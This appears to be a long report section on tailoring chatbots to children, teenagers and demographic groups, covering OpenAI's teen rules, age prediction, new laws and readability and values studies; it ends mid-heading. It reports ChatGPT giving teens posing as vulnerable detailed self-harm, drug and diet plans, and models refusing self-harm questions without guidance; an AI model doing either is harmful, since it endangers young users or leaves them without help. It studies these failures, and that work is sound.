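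Children may need different answers because they understand less. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, give the example of a child who asks how babies are made. A medically accurate answer could still be unsuitable for an eight-year-old if it included adult sexual detail. A short, concrete explanation and a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult would be enough. Young children may also misunderstand what they are talking to. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) cites studies in which children aged 2 to 7 often struggled to tell living beings from sociable machines. Children aged 6 to 11 still tended to attribute feelings to machines, for example by describing a voice assistant as "happy".

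Teenagers can understand most answers written for adults, so the case for treating them differently depends more on their judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites differences between teenagers and adults in how they perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and manage emotions. A teenager's request can also be part of the problem, as when someone with an eating disorder asks how to hide it. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked ChatGPT for such help. It usually warned them of the risks and then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, low-calorie diets or self-injury, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). An agent that only followed users' wishes would keep producing such plans.

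All this evidence concerns averages. Some 16-year-olds are more careful than some 30-year-olds, and nobody's judgement changes suddenly at 18. Supporters of an age limit can reply that an agent has no good way to measure maturity from a few messages, and that a careful 16-year-old would have the restricted version for two years at most.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that adults should be able to use ChatGPT almost as they like, but that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. If an adult asks, ChatGPT should flirt or help write a story in which a character dies by suicide, but it should do neither for a teenager. If a teenager has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents. If it cannot reach them and the danger is imminent, it will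 contact the authorities.

In December 2025 OpenAI added a set of Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, covering users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
- to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- to treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
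- to be open about what they can expect.

The model should take extra care over self-harm, sexual or romantic role play, explicit content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and eating disorders. It should also be careful when a teenager asks for help hiding unsafe behaviour. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the ban on first-person romantic role play applies even when the prompt is fictional, historical or educational.

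On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began moving teenagers into a separate version of ChatGPT, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The version's content rules build on the Under-18 Principles, and teenagers see no advertisements. The larger change is in how the agent presents itself. It should avoid using romantic language, making teenagers emotionally reliant on it, or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on youth and families, as saying that it also "shouldn't call itself a friend". Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break than adults do, and these stress that the user is talking to an AI and need not answer it straight away.

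The teen version also handles schoolwork requests differently. If a student seems to want an assignment done for them, it reminds them to use Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the problem in steps. Parents or teenagers can set hours when Study Mode is on by default. OpenAI cites research showing that people remember more when they recall and explain material themselves than when they only reread it.

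The developmental studies of children who think machines have feelings offer only weak support for the rules about relationships, because most of those children were too young for ChatGPT, which OpenAI intends for people aged 13 and over. Evidence about how teenagers use chatbots is more relevant. ABC News cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, in which more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for companionship and half used AI companions regularly. Many teenagers could therefore be affected, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures how many come to harm or whether a less friendly chatbot would help them.

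### How ChatGPT guesses who is a minor

Rules for teenagers do little if teenagers can avoid them by typing a false date of birth. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, how their use changes over time and, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the general topics the user discusses. When the company is unsure, it applies the teen version. It can also move someone to the teen version after they have used the adult version for months.

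This is implicit personalisation, and it can overrule what the user has stated. But the user can see the result, unlike the hidden guesses about race that Neplenbroek and colleagues found. The account settings show whether ChatGPT treats someone as under 18, and anyone it moves to the teen version gets an email. Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

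OpenAI's announcements of age prediction give no error rates. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since. The 12% figure does not measure how many adults the system wrongly restricted.

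The share of minors a system flags and the share of adults it wrongly flags both matter. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, minors hold 10% of them, and its system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. It flags 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults. The share is this high despite the 5% error rate because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

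A system like this typically gives each account a score for how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company chooses the threshold above which it restricts the account. A lower threshold catches more minors and more adults. The rates in this table are also invented:

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
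| High (flags 75% of minors, 1% of adults) | 75,000 | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Medium (flags 90% of minors, 5% of adults) | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low (flags 97% of minors, 15% of adults) | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one protects 15,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or about 2.4 adults for each extra minor. Moving from medium to low protects only 7,000 more minors and restricts another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. Whether that is justified depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a restricted adult can fix the problem in two minutes with a selfie, restricting 13 of them may be justified to keep one 14-year-old away from advice on starving herself. It is much harder to justify if many adults cannot or will not verify their age.

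The accuracy of the flags also depends on the share of users who are minors. If only 2% of the million accounts belonged to minors, the medium threshold would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be adults. On a service with few minors, such as one for accountants, most flags would therefore probably be wrong, even if the same system works well on ChatGPT.

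Appeals correct only one of the two errors, because an adult wrongly placed in the teen version has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old in the adult version may be happy there. OpenAI will therefore hear more about wrongly restricted adults than about missed minors. To find out how many minors its system misses, it would need to test the system on people whose ages it knows.

### What other companies do and what the law requires

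Meta announced interim measures for minors in 2025, after critics attacked internal standards that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. It removed that permission, began training its chatbots not to flirt with minors or describe self-harm to them, and blocked minors from chatbots that users had built for sexual role play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. These measures change what the chatbots will discuss, but don't create a separate product with its own study tools.

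Anthropic excludes minors instead of adapting to them. It flags conversations in which users say they are under 18, has been developing tools to detect other minors from conversational cues, and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, according to Particle News' *OpenAI tightens teen rules for ChatGPT and tests age prediction*. Exclusion removes the need to decide what a 15-year-old should hear. It also makes mistakes more serious, since an adult misclassified as a minor could lose their Anthropic account but would still have a restricted version of OpenAI's chatbot.

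Laws increasingly limit these choices. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough to include some general-purpose ones. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. A second Californian law, signed in September 2026, will replace those rules with stricter ones (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators that admit children will have to assess the risks to them before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits, and turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default.

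The old Californian rules for minors apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Under Adam's Law, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. Operating systems will collect a user's age when someone sets up a device and pass an age band to each app. For people who use a chatbot through a web browser, draft regulations would accept methods such as facial analysis and identity documents, but not a user's own statement of their age. An operator that excludes all minors avoids most of the other duties, so the law may lead more operators to exclude them.

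New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates conversation much more closely. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not offer to minors. These include obvious ones, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual content, but also ordinary parts of a chat, such as flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and anything framed as the chatbot's own opinion. An operator can offer these features only after checking that the user is an adult, so everyone else gets the restricted version by default. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

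The New York law also bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This would stop a chatbot from bringing up a lonely 14-year-old's break-up the next day to keep the conversation going. On a plain reading, it would also stop the chatbot from taking into account a 14-year-old's nut allergy when suggesting a recipe, or a past eating disorder when asked for a diet. Allowing older information only when it protects the user would be harder to enforce, but safer for some minors.

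Flattery is also hard to define. Popular AI (2026) asks, in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, where ordinary encouragement ends and prohibited flattery begins. A child who shares a first poem may need some praise to keep writing, but a company that could be fined for flattery may prefer a chatbot that gives no praise at all.

Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that also requires age estimation. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age. The American laws go further than this ban in one respect, because they require companies to find out which users are young.

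### Whether models can write for children

If an agent knows that it is talking to a nine-year-old, it still has to write something that a nine-year-old can read. Researchers often measure this with readability formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 11.1, which suits readers of 16 or 17. With 8 words per sentence and 1.2 syllables per word, the score falls to 1.7, which suits a child of about seven.

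Models from around 2024 were poor at hitting such targets. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) found that their answers were too difficult even when a prompt asked for an explanation for third-graders, who are eight or nine. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's standard answers were at an elementary-school level. *RephQA* (2025) tested four open models on public health questions and found that their answers became easier or harder as requested, but still missed the requested level.

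Oh and colleagues trained six versions of GPT-4o-mini, each for a different age group, from six-year-olds to adults, because no single prompt reliably produced text for a given grade. To create the training data, they had a model write answers under 54 combinations of grade and sentence length, then sorted the answers by their measured difficulty. Training raised the share of answers at the intended level by an average of 35.64 percentage points compared with prompting, and the models' accuracy on science questions hardly fell.

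The researchers used the same seven formulas to sort the training answers and score the results, so the improvement may look larger in the scores than it would to a reader. An eighth formula, which they had held back, showed similar gains, but it too measures only the length of words and sentences. The researchers also surveyed 208 adults, who ranked the answers in roughly the intended order of difficulty, but they did not test whether children could learn from the answers. One participant pointed out that a small child would struggle with a technical part of computer networking however clearly a model explained it.

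Arif and colleagues tested newer models on more than reading level. They wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects from bullying to online privacy, and put three versions of each to 13 models. One version gave no sign that the user was a child, another included hints such as a mention of a school friend, and the third stated the child's age range. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the age group. Hints raised the average score by 0.89 points, and stating the age range raised it by another 0.78. With the age range stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best scored 4.98.

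When nothing indicated that the user was a child, 88% of the answers were unsuitable for the age group. A model with no reason to suspect a child ought to write for an adult, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. It is better evidence that current models can adapt when a user's age is clear but often fail to infer it, which supports telling them the age. A language model scored the answers, rather than children or parents, although a child psychologist had reviewed the questions and the scoring criteria.

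Some dangerous failures don't show up in the average scores. Children are often advised to talk to a parent, but in some of the questions a parent or another relative might have been the one causing harm. Of 65 answers to such questions, about a quarter recommended a parent or relative without qualification, and fewer than a third explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. In longer conversations, where a simulated child kept asking follow-up questions, answer quality fell by as much as 0.96 points. Scores were also significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi, especially for smaller models.

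Language for children can also be too simple. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compared children's descriptions of pictures with a model's imitations and found that the model repeated itself more and used a less varied vocabulary, particularly of nouns. The researchers advise against using such models in children's education for now, because they might hold back children's vocabulary. The model was imitating children rather than writing for them, so the experiment does not show that answers for children have the same fault. The worry is still reasonable, because children learn words by meeting ones they do not yet know, and an agent that matched its vocabulary exactly to a child's would be over-accommodating.

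### Objections and replies

One version of the chatbot for everyone from 13 to 17 will patronise some of them. A 16-year-old who asks about expense ratios does not need to be told what a share is. OpenAI's principles rule out talking down to teenagers, and most of its changes affect what the agent will discuss and how it describes itself rather than how simply it writes. The homework reminder is harder to defend because it depends on a guess about motive. A student who has solved an equation and only wants to check the result may get a lesson instead. Companies could set looser rules for older teenagers, and California's scheme would make this easier because its age bands separate 13-to-15-year-olds from 16- and 17-year-olds.

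**Loss of access to information.** Teenagers have questions about sex, drugs and suicide that they may not want to ask anyone they know. If an agent refuses to answer, they may turn to a worse source. Arif and colleagues count a refusal without guidance as a failure, and found this in 84% of answers to questions about self-harm when the model had no sign that a child was asking. OpenAI responds that its teen version should offer safer alternatives and direct teenagers to people who can help. This works well if the agent explains what a drug does but declines to suggest a dose. It works less well for a student who wants to write a story about a friend's suicide, which Altman's rule would prevent. It doesn't help a teenager whose family is the problem, unless the agent suggests someone outside the family.

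Broad laws can also take away tools unrelated to companionship. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the New York law covered homework tutors, reading aids and accessibility software. The council represents companies that the law would restrict, but its concern has some basis. The final text exempts tools for customer service, research and technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics, a condition few general chatbots could meet.

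**Privacy.** A company that wants to treat minors differently has to find out which users are minors, so it has to check adults too. Altman accepts that asking adults for identity documents compromises their privacy but considers the trade-off worthwhile. Some users disagree, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who threatened to cancel a subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

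The laws offer some privacy protection. New York requires companies to provide more than one way of proving age, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the information immediately afterwards. California's draft regulations would allow cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else. These safeguards work well for identity checks but do less about age prediction, which analyses when people use a chatbot and what they talk about. The alternative in the Californian law is to give everyone the protections for minors, which requires no information about anybody but restricts every adult.

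**Misclassified adults.** TechRadar reports that some paying adult subscribers have been put in the teen version, and suggests that this is most likely to happen to people with new accounts, late-night habits or an interest in teenage topics. If so, teachers who plan lessons for 14-year-olds and parents who ask about a teenager's exams may be misclassified more often than other adults. Guessing age from a voice would cause similar problems, since speech models handle that cue badly. The main reply is that adults can see the mistake and correct it permanently, which they can't do with most guesses an agent makes about them. But this doesn't help adults who have no suitable document, do not trust the company with their face, or never notice that their chatbot has started to treat them as a child.

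## Whether a person's group predicts what that person needs

Companies can design a chatbot for users aged 13 to 17 because they and lawmakers have decided what minors should see. For adults, age or nationality is only a clue to what a person needs, and it is a better clue when members of the group have more in common and differ more from everyone else. A user's country does determine some needs, such as which tax rules apply to their savings. Beyond such cases, the evidence on needs is indirect, because most researchers have measured how people talk, which answers they prefer or what they believe rather than what they need from an agent.

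### What age predicts

*Being Old Doesn't Mean Acting Old* (Wolters, Georgila and colleagues, 2009) analysed 447 conversations in which 50 people, 26 aged 52 to 84 and 24 aged 18 to 29, booked medical appointments by voice. They thought they were talking to an automated system, but a hidden researcher chose its replies so that speech recognition errors would not affect the results. The researchers counted features of each person's speech and had a program group people by these counts alone, without using their ages.

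The program found two styles. "Social" users treated the system much as they would a receptionist. Over nine calls, they used about 350 words on average and said "please" about 15 times. "Factual" users used about 99 words and said "please" three times. Nearly all the social users were older, but 35% of the older users were factual, as were 96% of the younger ones. Among older users, neither gender nor education nor any of four tests of mental ability predicted a person's style. The comparison involved only about 20 older people, most of them well educated, so it could have missed a moderate link.

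Age was still a useful clue in this sample. A system that treated everyone as factual would have suited 32 of the 50 users. One that treated only the older users as social would have suited 40, if the three users whom the program could not clearly classify count as social. But nine of its ten mistakes would have involved older people. Behaviour was a better guide, and the difference appeared within the first three calls, when social users made about four sociable remarks per call and factual users about one. Wolters and colleagues concluded that a system should adapt to people's behaviour, not their age.

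A much larger study found that age mattered more. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two unnamed models at once and pick the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

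These differences are real, but ranks can exaggerate them. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move one of them several places. The overall winner, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the favourite of older users in both countries. Even if age predicts which model a person will prefer, a designer would still have to find out why older users preferred a particular model.

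### How much a label explains

Researchers often measure a label's value by R², the share of the variation in people's answers that it explains. The spread that remains is √(1 − R²) times the original spread. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lies within countries, which leaves about 20% between them. Since √0.8 is about 0.89, knowing a person's country reduces the typical error in guessing their values by only about 11%.

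A person's country is a poor guide to what that person values, partly because countries differ less than people tend to suppose. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Other characteristics also predict poorly. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, a study of how people label pieces of text, found that facts about the labellers explained less than 10% of the variation in their labels in many tasks. Where such facts explained little, adding them to a model's prompt also had little effect.

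Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared labels with evidence about the individual. They trained a model to predict people's ratings of such things as hate speech, toxic replies and political opinions. Sometimes the model knew nothing about the person. Sometimes it had their demographics, some of their earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of their values that another model had written from those ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information helped:

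information = average of [log p(answer, given the information) − log p(answer, given nothing)]

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Earlier ratings improved predictions most. Demographics brought small and mostly insignificant gains, except on American political opinions, which party affiliation predicted strongly. This exception does little to support group-based adaptation, because an agent that matched its political answers to a user's party would mostly be repeating the user's opinions.

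People did fall into groups, but not mainly demographic ones. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into just two groups by their past ratings, the groups kept 60% of the useful information about individuals on toxicity and 51% on political opinion. As with the booking system, grouping people by behaviour worked better than grouping them by age.

Demographics are most useful when the agent has no other information about the user. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and other subjects. They asked GPT-4o to predict which of several statements a person had agreed with, and compared its predictions with those of simple statistical rules.

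| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 statements of the person's values | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements of the person's values | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among people with similar views | 73.7% |

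Demographics improved GPT-4o's predictions about as much as 50 statements of the person's own values, which no new user will have supplied. But the model would have done better by predicting the same answer for everyone in the world. Much of the gain from demographics may therefore have come from correcting the model's poor starting guesses. The last row shows that people's other answers contained far more information than GPT-4o used.

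No method could predict people's survey answers with 100% accuracy, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Park and Bernstein (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews, and had the participants repeat the surveys two weeks later to measure this inconsistency.

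Once an agent has good evidence about a person, knowing their demographic group can add almost nothing. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), a model given people's demographics and descriptions of their values predicted their answers with 90.78% accuracy, compared with 90.54% without the demographics. However, Sorensen and colleagues usually got their best predictions by combining demographics with value profiles, so demographics can still help.

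### Naming the user's country

A developer who wants to use nationality has to put it into the prompt, and the wording matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using 13 countries and a local language for each. The researchers measured the distance between a model's answer and the answers of real people in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37 when the prompt named no country. The table shows how much each wording reduced it.

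| Model | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

When the user said where they were from, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 but ended up only 0.007 closer to those of the user's compatriots. Most of the shift probably came from the change of language, since asking in the local language without mentioning the country moved the answers by 0.137. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to predict the compatriots' answers, the distance shrank by about a fifth. GPT-5.4 could evidently predict some national differences that it did not take into account when answering the user.

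Perhaps the model should not have applied the views common in a user's country. A person who mentions being from Egypt has not asked to hear what most Egyptians think, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether an agent should adjust. But it is hard to defend an answer that changes because of the user's country and gets no closer to what people there believe. The gap between the model's answer and those beliefs could not have closed completely, because the model gave one answer and people in a country give many.

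The models did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Predictions improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models had smaller errors to correct. The models predicted large, familiar differences between countries much better than small ones.

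Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, got more encouraging results from a different survey. Most of the eight models they tested were initially closest to American values, and seven moved towards another country's values when prompted to. Japan and China remained difficult, even for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the survey scores whole countries, so a perfect match would not show that a model could describe an individual Japanese user.

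Models are also poor at judging which groups differ from each other. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared the differences between groups in real data with the differences between a model's imitations of those groups. The correlations were weak or negative, with a maximum of 0.30. The cue that signals a user's group can also affect a model's answers more than the group itself. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), answers to the same group under different cues differed more than answers to different groups under the same cue.

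### Accuracy at the expense of the individual

A model can get better at predicting people on average by treating each of them as a typical member of their group. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether this happens. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, and had seven models answer under three conditions:

- with no profile, so that the model gave its general view
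- with a demographic profile that listed the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status
- with a dialogue of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which another model had played the user on the basis of the same profile.

Value alignment accuracy is the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ r(Mᵤ, Hᵤ)

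N is the number of people, Mᵤ is the model's 55 answers for person u, and Hᵤ is that person's real answers. The correlation r is 1 if the model's answers and the person's rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A model can score well above 0 without any information about the person, because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some of the same questions.

The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre of the group than the person's own answers are:

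rate = share of people for whom d(Mᵤ, C) < d(Hᵤ, C)

C is the median answer to each question among the group's real members, and d is the straight-line distance across all 55 questions. The researchers averaged the rate over six ways of grouping people, such as by age or education. The rate was about 50% when they replaced the model's answers with those of another real member of the group.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Homogenised, profile | Homogenised, dialogue |
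|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
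| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Zhong and colleagues found that profiles made five of seven models more accurate. On all six attributes, the same five models also homogenised people within groups more than chance would explain, which the researchers checked by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. They conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with stereotypes of their groups.

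A high rate need not mean that the model answered badly. Suppose a group has three members, who answer 2, 5 and 8 to a question, and the model, given only their group, answers 5 for all of them. The group's median is also 5, so the model's distance from the median is 0, while the members' distances are 3, 0 and 3. The members who answered 2 and 8 count as homogenised because the model's answer is closer to the median than theirs. The member who answered 5 does not, because both distances are 0.

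Yet 5 is the model's best guess. It is wrong by 2 points on average, while answering 2 for everyone would be wrong by 3. Picking one of the three answers at random for each person would look more lifelike but be wrong by about 2.7. Any good guess from a label alone will be near the group's centre, so the homogenisation rate partly measures how little information the label contains.

A low rate does not show that a model has recognised an individual, either. Without a profile, each model gives all 1,000 people the same answers, yet Zhong and colleagues report a rate of about 50% in this condition, the same as for real people. Dialogue cut GPT-5.1's rate to 32.4%, but also made it less accurate than it had been with no information. Its answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person's own. They had little chance of doing so, because the simulated user's remarks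 came from the profile and contained nothing about the real person's values.

Real conversations should contain more information about a person than a profile does. When Zhong and colleagues tried 80 of them, three of the four models they tested gave answers further from the group's centre than they had with a profile. However, the researchers did not measure whether these answers suited the people better. In the simulated career dialogues, GPT-5.1's rate stayed above 80% after one turn and after three, and fell to 23.6% only after all five. A brief conversation may therefore do little to reduce a label's influence on a model's answers.

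Zhong and colleagues have evidence against the idea that models are simply making their best guess. Adding a profile lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy score from 0.599 to 0.550, but the model still homogenised 69.4% of people, which good guessing cannot explain because the guesses got worse. However, this model's homogenisation rate differed from chance on only three of the six attributes, so its guesses may have moved towards the middle of each scale rather than the centre of each group.

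Another of their measures gives better evidence of stereotyping. It is the ratio of the distances between groups in a model's answers to the distances between the real groups. A model that placed everyone at the centre of their own group would score about 1. QwQ-32B scored 1.77 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.46, so both exaggerated the differences between groups, which makes guesses worse. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95, so its high homogenisation rate looks more like cautious guessing from limited information than stereotyping.

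One preliminary result for GPT-5.1 fits that explanation less well. The rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3% when the researchers added statements of the person's real values to the profile, although evidence about an individual should move answers away from the group's centre. Some of the statements, such as that the user values family, may have been too common to distinguish anyone.

Guessing is no excuse when the task is to produce a variety of people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models invent survey respondents, 100 at a time, for categories such as women aged 30 to 39. They then measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest invented one, and divided this by the distance to the nearest other real person:

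coverage gap = d₉₅(real to invented) ÷ d₉₅(real to real)

The subscript refers to the 95th percentile of the distances, which focuses on the people with the poorest matches. A second sample of real people would score about 1. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two surveys. In the main tests, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately, at random, from the real answers to that question. The program had the advantage of access to those answers. Stronger models or longer prompts narrowed the gap. Three of the models, including Llama 3.3 70B, generated people who resembled typical respondents and left the unusual ones without a match. A company that tested its investment adviser on such a population would seldom encounter a 72-year-old saving for a newborn grandchild.

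## Whether adapted agents serve people better

An agent doesn't have to judge a user's beliefs correctly to be useful, and doing so doesn't guarantee that it will help more than a standard agent. To learn whether adaptation helps, researchers have to compare how people do with adapted and standard agents. Few have done so, mostly with a few dozen people, and they have measured different things. Some asked whether people liked or trusted the agent, while others checked whether people completed a task or felt better after two weeks of use. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an investor may enjoy talking to an adviser who flatters him but lose money on the advice.

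Adapting an agent to a user's group is justified only if different groups do better with different versions. If older and younger people both do better with short menus, a designer should give everyone short menus and has no reason to ask anyone's age. A study of older people alone therefore cannot show that agents should adapt to age.

### Shorter menus and extra confirmations

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, tends to decline with age, so design guidelines recommend that voice systems offer older people only a few options at a time. One set recommends three at most. Wolters, Georgila and colleagues tested this advice in their appointment-booking experiment, reported in *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems* (2009). They used results from 48 of the 50 participants, half of them aged 52 or over and half under 30. Each person used nine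 versions of the system, which offered one, two or four options at a time and either asked the user to confirm each choice, repeated the choice in the next question, or did neither. After each call, users spent about five minutes on a questionnaire and then tried to recall the appointment, which was scored out of seven points.

Neither offering fewer options at a time nor confirming users' choices made a detectable difference to task success. Both age groups booked more than 90% of their appointments with the right professional, whichever version they used. Older users scored 6.0 for recall with one option at a time and a confirmation after every choice, and 6.6 with four options and no confirmations. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The quarter of users with the weakest working memory did not benefit either.

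The help did make calls longer. When the system offered one option at a time and confirmed every choice, a typical call took older users 27 turns, counting each contribution by either side, compared with 10 when it offered four options and confirmed nothing. Younger users needed 23 turns and 9 turns respectively, so the version designed to help older people slowed them down slightly more than it slowed younger users.

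Vipperla, Wolters and Renals (2012), in *Spoken Dialogue Interfaces for Older People*, suggest that users had little to remember because they could accept the first appointment that fitted their diary. Offering fewer options also makes a conversation longer, which gives people more time to forget how it began. The guidelines were right that working memory declines with age, but wrong about how much of it this task needed. A 72-year-old comparing five funds by their fees might well want a shorter list, since she would have to keep several figures in mind at once. Even then, knowing how she copes with the task would be more useful than knowing her age. In an earlier study of telephone menus that Wolters and colleagues cite, hearing, working memory and attention predicted how well people did, and age did not improve the prediction once the researchers had accounted for these.

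The experiment had limited room to show an improvement, because nearly everyone remembered nearly everything. It also left out a common reason for confirmations, that real systems mishear people, because a hidden researcher did the listening. Systems of that period misheard older people more often. When Vipperla and colleagues ran speech recognition software on recordings from the US Supreme Court, its error rate was 9.3 percentage points higher for speakers aged 60 to 85 than for those aged 30 to 45. Adjusting the software to each speaker's voice did not close the gap. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but wherever it still fails, a confirmation lets the user catch the mistake. It makes sense for a system to ask for confirmation when it is unsure what it heard, and it can measure that uncertainty without knowing the user's age.

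Designers can also build for older users and give the result to everybody. Vipperla and colleagues used the recorded calls to create simulated callers for training a system. Simulations based on older people covered both age groups fairly well, while those based on younger people could not reproduce how older people behaved. A system trained on the simulated older callers learned to run conversations more flexibly. The researchers tested it only on other simulated callers, so whether it would help real ones is unknown.

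### Elderspeak and comprehension

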